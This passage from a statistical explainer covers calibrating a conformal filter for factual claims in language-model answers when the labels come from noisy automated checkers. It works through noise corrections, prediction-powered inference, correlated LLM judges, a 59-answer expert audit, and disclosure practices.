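The table assumes correct labels. Suppose instead that an automated labeler has the same misconceptions as the scorer, as in the earlier example where the real error was always five points above the permitted error. With 5,000 answers, the real probability is 85%, give or take 0.4 points. With 50,000 answers it is still 85%, because more answers reduce the spread but not the bias.

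If the aim is to land close to 90%, the 50 carefully labeled answers do better on average once the automated labeler's bias exceeds about four points. The team can calculate the spread before labeling anything, but it can't measure the bias from the automated labels alone, so it needs some careful labels to choose between the two methods.

### Correcting the threshold for known error rates

If the team knows how often the labeler makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards from the noisy labels. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, do this for image classifiers. In their simplest model, a random draw from all the classes replaces the true label with probability ε. At any threshold there are then three shares:

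- C, the share of prediction sets that contain the true label.
- N, the share that contain the noisy label.
- U, the share that would contain a label drawn at random.

A noisy label is the true one with probability 1 − ε and a random one otherwise, so N = (1 − ε)C + εU, and therefore

C = (N − εU)/(1 − ε).

The team can estimate N and U from the calibration data, then calculate C for every threshold and choose the threshold where C is 1 − α.

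Their largest test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with ε = 0.2 and a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary calibration on the noisy labels gave sets of about 500 classes, which contained the true label 99.9% of the time. The corrected threshold gave sets of about 21 classes and coverage of 92%. With clean labels, the sets had about 17 classes.

The correction comes with a safety margin for estimation error, which the team adds to the target. If γ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails for a particular calibration set, the margin is

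(1 + ε)/(1 − ε) × √( ln(4/γ) / 2n ).

In the ImageNet test, with 25,000 calibration examples, the margin was 1.9 points. With only 50 examples, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, it would be 21 points, which would raise a 90% target to 111%. No threshold can meet that target, so the prediction sets would have to include every class. With 5,000 examples, the margin falls to about two points. This correction therefore suits large sets of cheap labels.

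The adaptive method of Sesia and colleagues allows a different error rate for each pair of classes. It needs an error matrix, a table with the probability of each true label given each observed one. It uses this matrix and the noisy data to estimate how far label errors move the coverage at each threshold (Δ in the previous section), then adjusts the target by that amount. If the matrix is known only within a range, a second version uses the range and produces larger sets. Penso and colleagues found that with 1,000 classes, the method's safety margin became so large that every set contained every class. Claims have only two labels, so this particular problem wouldn't arise.

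Both corrections assume that the error rates are known. They are known in *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (Penso, Goldberger and colleagues, 2025), where each user randomly changes their own label with a known probability before sending it. The team has to estimate a fact-checker's error rates from careful checks. Both corrections also assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label, which is doubtful for claims, as the previous section explained.

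Applying the idea to claims takes an extra step, because the filter's guarantee concerns r, which depends on many labels at once. Suppose the labeler accepts each false claim with probability a and rejects each true claim with probability b, and that all its mistakes are independent. At a candidate threshold, give every retained claim a weight of

- (1 − a)/(1 − a − b) if the labeler accepted it, or
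- −a/(1 − a − b) if the labeler rejected it.

These weights average 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The product of the weights of an answer's retained claims therefore averages 1 if all those claims are true and 0 if any is false. The mean of this product over the calibration set estimates the share of answers whose retained claims are all true.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the weights are 1.07 for an accepted claim and −0.27 for a rejected one. An answer with 15 retained claims, all accepted, counts as 2.6 clean answers, because it must offset clean answers in which the labeler wrongly rejected a claim. This makes the estimate noisy. With 500 answers of 15 retained claims each, nearly all clean, the estimated share of clean answers has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points.

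Linked labels do more damage, because a larger calibration set doesn't help. Suppose an answer has exactly two false claims, and the labeler always accepts or rejects them together, such as a wrong birth year and the wrong age that follows from it. The product should average 0, but it averages 0.2 × 1.07² + 0.8 × 0.27², or about 0.28, so such answers count on average as more than a quarter clean.

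### Combining a small careful sample with many automated labels

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, avoids the need for an error matrix. It takes a first estimate from a large set of automated labels and corrects it with a small set that has both automated and careful labels. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, use it for calibration. Applied to claims at one candidate threshold, it would work like this:

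1. Filter 5,000 answers and let the automated labeler check them. Suppose it rejects at least one retained claim in 6% of them.
2. Filter another 200 answers and have both careful people and the labeler check the retained claims. Suppose the people find an incorrect claim in 20 answers (10%) and the labeler in 12 (6%).
3. Add the difference to the first estimate: 6% + (10% − 6%) = 10%.

The result is right on average however bad the labeler is, because the labeler's bias appears in both steps and cancels. The labeler's quality affects only the precision. Suppose the people and the labeler both find an error in ten of the 200 answers, the people alone find one in another ten, and the labeler alone finds one in two more. The combined estimate then has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for the 200 careful labels alone. The team would need about 300 careful labels to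 match that precision, so the 5,000 automated labels add about as much precision as 100 more careful ones. If the people and the labeler disagreed on more than about 18 of the 200 answers, the automated labels would make the estimate less precise.

To set the threshold, the team starts with one that deletes everything and lowers it in small steps. At each step it calculates an upper confidence limit for the error rate, and it stops when the limit reaches α. The resulting guarantee is stronger than the basic theorem's, which holds on average over calibration sets. It keeps the real error rate at or below α with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and so accounts for the spread in the table above.

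For small samples, Einbinder, Ringel and Romano recommend adding two upper limits, one on how often the labeler rejects something in a filtered answer and one on how often people find an error in an answer where the labeler rejects nothing. This is similar to the α + δ bound, but with a measured value in place of δ. The second limit can use up much of the permitted error. If people carefully check 50 answers and find no errors that the labeler missed, the limit is still 4.7% at 91% confidence, almost half of a 10% error level. With 200 answers it is 1.2%.

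They tested the method on ImageNet with a coverage target of 85%, using a classifier with about 81% accuracy to fill in missing labels. When they pooled these labels with the true ones without correction, coverage fell below the target because the filled-in labels were the classifier's own top predictions, which always looked easy to predict. The version with two limits gave the best results when there were few true labels. A third version, which relies on a large-sample approximation, was less safe. With 130 true labels, it missed the target in 18% of runs instead of the permitted 10%.

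This method extends to claims better than the error matrix does. At a given threshold, a filtered answer either contains an incorrect claim or doesn't, so links between its labels don't matter. The careful annotators also need to check only the claims that score above the lowest threshold under consideration.

The method requires the carefully labelled answers and the automatically labelled ones to come from the same source, and the team must choose the labeler without using the careful labels. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) points out that the original method assumes a good model is already available, and that an analyst who has to train one must set aside some of the labelled data for training. Similarly, if the team improves the labeler's prompt by studying its mistakes on the 200 carefully labelled answers, it needs a new set for the correction.

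*How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses automated labels to make coverage more even across kinds of input, while preserving the usual guarantee on average coverage. It also provides a rule for how much weight to give these labels.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model as a judge to certify that another's failure rate is below a limit. It estimates how often the judge flags bad responses, and how often it flags good ones, from a small human-labelled sample. Because the test judges whole responses, it could also apply to filtered answers once the threshold is fixed.

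For example, suppose the judge flags 90% of answers that contain a false claim and 2% of those that don't. If the real error rate were 10%, the judge would flag 0.9 × 10% + 0.02 × 90%, or 10.8%. The filter passes if the judge flags clearly fewer than that. With 200 human-labelled answers, 20 of which contain a false claim, and 10,000 judged ones, the formula puts the cutoff at 8.8%, which corresponds to a real error rate of about 7.8%. The judge helps, because with only the 200 human labels the observed error rate would have to be below 6.5%.

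With a judge that flags 80% of bad answers and 10% of clean ones, the filter would pass only if its real error rate were below about 4.8%, so the team would do better to use the human labels alone. Feng and colleagues derive how good a judge must be before it is worth using. In their simulations, variants of prediction-powered inference were more likely than their own method to certify a good model. They accept this loss because their method keeps the judge's two flagging rates explicit, which helps a user choose a judge. Their experiments with real data cover offensive comments and unsafe responses, not factual claims.

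### Marking doubtful claims incorrect

The simplest remedy is to reject every claim the labeler isn't sure about. Doing so can raise r but never lower it, however the labels in an answer are linked, so the remedy carries over to claims without further assumptions. With an entailment model, the team can do this by raising the cut-off β that *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* uses to define a correct claim.

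The drawback is that the filter deletes more claims. In the earlier example, with one false and nine true claims per answer and a target of 80%, if the labeler labels a random tenth of the true claims as incorrect, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.92 and the filter keeps 15% of the true claims instead of 36%. The loss is smaller if the doubtful claims mostly have low confidence scores, since the filter would have deleted many of them anyway.

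*Calibration Is Not Verification* (Rahali, Wang and Liu, 2026) used this rule in a filter for answers that combine the output of several language models. Claims labelled "not enough information" counted as unsupported. In biographies, GPT-4o gave that label to 54% of claims and marked only 5% as refuted. At a target of 90%, the filter kept about 3% of the supported claims and left 60% of answers empty. On medical questions, where 89% of claims were supported, it kept 37% of the supported claims and left 16% of answers empty.

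Some of the 54% were surely false, so the rule isn't responsible for all of this loss. But when people compared filtered and unfiltered answers and had a preference, they found the filtered one more useful only 18% of the time.

Marking doubtful claims incorrect protects the user only if the labeler doubts the false claims it would otherwise accept. A labeler that reads the false sentence about *Kick* on Wikipedia has no reason to doubt it. The rule doesn't catch such mistakes, but it may still help, because the extra false rejections raise the threshold. The team can't know how much it helps without careful labels.

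### Requiring several labelers to agree

The team could also accept a claim only if several labelers accept it. If three labelers each accept 20% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, all three accept only 0.8% of false claims. However, the rule also rejects more true claims: if each labeler rejects 5% of them, the rule rejects 14%.

Automated labelers' mistakes aren't independent, though. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models label the same items and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. The average correlation between two judges was 0.39. The study converts this into a number of effective votes with the formula

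k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 50 in number, although independent mistakes would have produced less than one such item.

Voting among the nine judges could not have corrected those items, because no judge chose the right label. But not all of these items would be dangerous in a calibration set. Just over half of the wrong verdicts on them were "contradiction", which calibration treats as a rejection, so at most about half could be false acceptances.

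With a correlation of 0.39, a second labeler that also accepts a fifth of false claims would accept about half of the false claims that the first one accepted. If the two were independent, it would accept only a fifth of them. Requiring both labelers to accept a claim therefore reduces false acceptances, but much less than it would if they were independent.

Like marking doubtful claims incorrect, the rule carries over to claims, because each added labeler can only turn acceptances into rejections. But choosing the labelers uses up careful labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) notes that, for panels in general, a larger pool can add information but also uses up the data available for calibration and validation. If the team tries 20 combinations of labelers on its 50 careful answers and keeps the best, that combination's measured error rate will probably be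 too low.

### An audit of 59 answers

All these methods leave some doubt about the labeler, which the team can limit with a direct check. Suppose it wants to tell users that an answer has no false claims with a probability of 90%. It can allow 5% for errors that the labeler would catch and 5% for errors that the labeler would miss:

1. Calibrate the filter on a large set of automated labels with α = 0.05, and then fix the threshold.
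2. Draw fresh answers at random, filter them, and have the same labeler check the retained claims.
3. Set aside the answers in which it rejects anything, and continue until there are 59 answers that it accepts in full.
4. Have experts check every retained claim in those 59 answers, using better evidence than the labeler had.

If the experts find no false claims in 59 answers that the labeler accepts in full, the team can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a false claim in such an answer is below 5%. If the chance were 5%, the probability of finding none in 59 answers would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Fifty-eight answers would not be enough, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1%.

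The real error rate is then at most about 10%, the sum of this 5% and the 5% that the calibration permits, as in the α + δ bound.

If each answer retained 15 claims, the experts would check 885 claims. That would cost about $2,200 at the professional annotators' rate, though specialists would charge more.

The answers have to be fresh because the calibration answers determined the threshold. In the nine-answer example, the threshold is 0.71 because one answer has an incorrect claim with exactly that score, so the claims above the threshold in those nine answers aren't a fair sample of what later users will see. The team may also have rewritten the labeler's prompt after seeing its mistakes on the calibration answers, in which case the labeler will do better on them than on new ones.

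The experts check retained claims because only those reach the user, but they have to count answers rather than claims. Rahali and colleagues had people check 198 retained claims from 42 questions, and 34 were refuted or lacked enough evidence. Those 34 claims could be spread over 34 answers or concentrated in a handful, with very different implications for the guarantee.

Empty answers would make the audit easier to pass, because the labeler accepts them in full and they contain no false claims. The team should exclude them and check 59 answers that have at least one claim. The 10% total still holds, because empty answers can only lower the real error rate. The experts might also check less carefully if they knew that the labeler had accepted every answer they were given. Mixing in some rejected answers would prevent this, as long as those don't count towards the 59.

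The team has to fix the size of the audit in advance. If the experts find one false claim, the upper limit rises to 7.8% and the total to about 13%. Drawing another 59 answers and reporting only the second, clean batch would invalidate the calculation. An audit that allows for one false claim needs 93 answers for the same 5% limit. The larger audit may be worth the money, because even if the labeler misses a false claim in only 1% of the answers it accepts, the experts will find one in a 59-answer audit 45% of the time.

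The team could instead directly check a sample of all filtered answers, including those the labeler rejects. If the real error rate were 5%, checking about 180 answers would give an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 10%. The audit can be smaller because calibration has already limited the errors the labeler catches. This advantage disappears if the labeler misses many errors.

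The calibrated 5% is an average over calibration sets, which is why step 1 uses a large one. With 5,000 answers, the actual rate for a single threshold has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so the average is good enough. With 50 answers, the standard deviation is 2.7 points, and the labeler could easily reject something in 7% of filtered answers. The team can check the actual rate with little effort by running the labeler on a few thousand fresh filtered answers and counting those in which it rejects something.

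### What to disclose

Anyone who publishes a stated probability should publish enough for readers to judge the labels behind it:

- The labeler. For a program, this means the model, its version, its prompt and any search tool. For people, it means their qualifications and how many judged each claim. If the labeler also wrote the answers or the confidence scores, readers should know that too.
- The reference and its date, such as a Wikipedia snapshot from April 2023.
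- The label rules, including how they treat opinions, partly true claims, claims without enough evidence and split votes.
- The size of the calibration set, the error level, and the share of answers that come out empty.
- The size of the audit, how the team drew the answers, who checked them, and what they found.
- The labeler's two error rates, for false acceptances and false rejections, preferably among the retained claims.

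A single agreement figure can't replace the false acceptance and false rejection rates. Rahali and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with human labels on 200 claims and found 85% agreement. The model accepted nine of the 28 claims that people had marked unsupported (32%), so it must have rejected 21 of the other 172 (12%). Because the false acceptance rate is based on only 28 claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 52%.

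They conclude that the real share of clean answers may be lower than the measured one. But GPT-5.1 only audited the labels, and GPT-4o assigned the ones that set the threshold, so the 32% does not measure GPT-4o's labeling. People also rejected only 14% of the 200 claims, while GPT-4o rejected 59% of the claims in the biographies. Either the 200 claims were unusual or GPT-4o was much stricter than the people, and we can't tell which without knowing how the sample was drawn.

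For the audit described above, a short statement for users might be: "We calibrated this filter on 5,000 answers so that our automated checker would object to at most 5% of filtered answers. Experts then checked 59 new answers that the checker had accepted and found no false claims. We are 95% confident that at most 10% of filtered answers contain a false claim."
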